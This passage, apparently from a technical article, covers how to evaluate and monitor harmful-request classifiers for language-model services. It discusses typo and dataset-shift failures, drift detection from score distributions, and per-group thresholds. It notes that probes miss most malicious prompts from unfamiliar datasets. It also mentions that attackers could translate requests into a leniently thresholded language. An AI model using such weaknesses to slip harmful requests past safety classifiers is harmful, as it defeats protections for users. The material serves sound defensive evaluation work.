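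Typos lowered the single-token probe's performance by 12 points. David and colleagues cut that loss to 0.6 points by adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and reading the activations at the end of that text. These tests used prompts from the same 29 datasets the probes were trained on. Prompts from unfamiliar datasets hurt performance far more than typos did. When the researchers held out whole datasets, the single-token probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate, even with no typos and with the threshold reset for each dataset.

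Most of the additional classifier errors were missed attacks, so the experiment isn't evidence that people who type carelessly get more false alarms. The researchers also don't claim that their combination of typing errors matches how any real group types. An evaluator could test that with messages from people who type on phones, have dyslexia or write in a second language.

### Pairing groups and periods from real traffic

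Seegmiller and Preum's study offers a way to build source–target pairs from groups of users instead of published datasets. They divided WildChat's English prompts in three ways:

| Division | Groups | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 successive periods; the source ends before the target period | 64 |
| Type of user | 8 groups, by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day | 8 × 7 = 56 |
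| Place | 9 cities or regions, such as California, Paris and Tokyo | 9 × 8 = 72 |

For each pair, they fine-tuned one language model on prompts from the source group and another on prompts from the target group, then had GPT-4o compare the two models' answers to a separate set of target-group prompts. Martin and Roger used the same control when they compared transfer with direct training. When the source and target differed in time period, the source-trained model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. When they differed in user type or place, it lost about 88% and won no more than 2%.

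These results concern the quality of answers, not the detection of harm, and the second figure should be interpreted cautiously. By one common measure of text similarity, prompts differed slightly less between user types than between periods, yet the losses were twice as high. This is possibly because both models in each comparison between periods were trained on the same early prompts, while in the comparisons between user types their training data did not overlap. Frequent users also repeated the same templates, so near-copies of the test prompts may have helped the model trained on their group.

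The design would suit harmful-request classifiers. An evaluator could train a classifier and set its threshold on one group's prompts, test it on another group's, and compare it with a classifier trained on the second group. To measure false positive rates, the evaluator would only need to check benign prompts by hand. With 1,000 prompts per group, as in Seegmiller and Preum's test sets, a false positive rate of 1% would have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points.

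After deployment, an operator can look for changes without any labels. Leong compares the classifier's latest scores with a fixed set of reference scores. For every possible score *x*, the monitor computes the share of scores at or below *x* in each set, and then takes the largest difference:

*D* = max*ₓ* |F_recent(*x*) − F_reference(*x*)|

The monitor raises an alarm when *D* passes a level rarely reached in test streams without a change. It detected 86.8% of the changes, counting only cases where it raised no alarm on a matching stream without a change. With a window of 100 scores, detection took about 40 prompts on average.

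An alarm shows that the classifier's scores have changed, but the classifier may be as accurate as before. Leong's reference prompts were benign and most of the new ones were harmful, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed. On mixed traffic like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

Such a monitor can easily miss a change in a small group's scores. If a group sends 10% of the prompts, even a complete change in its scores can move the overall distribution by at most 0.10. When two samples of 100 scores come from the same distribution, *D* exceeds about 0.19 by chance in 5% of comparisons, so a shift of 0.10 is hard to detect with samples of that size. To detect such a change, an operator has to monitor the group's scores separately.

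### One threshold or several

If a classifier has a false positive rate of 5% for one group and 1% for everyone else, the operator can keep one threshold for everyone, set a separate one for that group, or judge the whole system by how well it works for the group it serves worst.

With a single threshold, prompts with the same score are treated the same way, and the operator doesn't need to know who the user is. But the same score can mean different things in different groups. In Sabadin and colleagues' study, one system, a toxicity classifier with a threshold of 0.5, typically gave harmless sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese.

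Separate thresholds can equalise the false positive rates, at a cost that depends on why they differ. Suppose scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful requests score 3 points higher than benign ones on average. A threshold that flags 1% of benign requests then catches 75% of harmful ones. For the group with a 5% false positive rate, there are two simple possibilities:

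| Why the group's rate is higher | Harmful caught, shared threshold (5% false positives) | Harmful caught, own threshold (1% false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| All its scores are 0.7 too high | 91% | 75% |
| Only its benign requests score 0.7 too high | 75% | 50% |

In the first case, a separate threshold gives the group the same error rates as everyone else. In the second, the classifier is worse at ranking the group's harmful requests above its harmless ones, and a threshold that gives the group the same false positive rate as other users misses half of its harmful requests. The group's AUROC distinguishes the two cases, since it would be 0.98 in the first, the same as for other users, and 0.95 in the second. The toxicity classifier's AUROC was only 0.53 in French and 0.62 in Portuguese, so separate thresholds for those languages would mostly reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

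Attackers could also exploit separate thresholds by translating a harmful request into a language with a more lenient threshold. An operator can usually recognise a prompt's language, but to apply thresholds by profession or ethnicity it would have to collect personal information or guess, and users could lie.

A worst-group score shows poor results on a small group that an average could hide. However, when many groups have noisy rates, the worst rate is partly due to chance, as the simulation with ten languages shows. The score also depends on how the evaluator defines the groups, and it leaves out any group they didn't include. An evaluator who uses the worst false positive rate also needs the worst detection rate, because a classifier that never flags anything has no false positives in any group.

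For most services, the best starting point is a single threshold, with both error rates published for each group. A separate threshold for a group makes sense when the operator can recognise the group from the prompt itself and the classifier ranks that group's harmful requests above its harmless ones as reliably as it does for other groups. If the ranking is less reliable, the classifier needs better training data from that group. A worst-group score with a confidence interval can help the operator decide where to collect data first.
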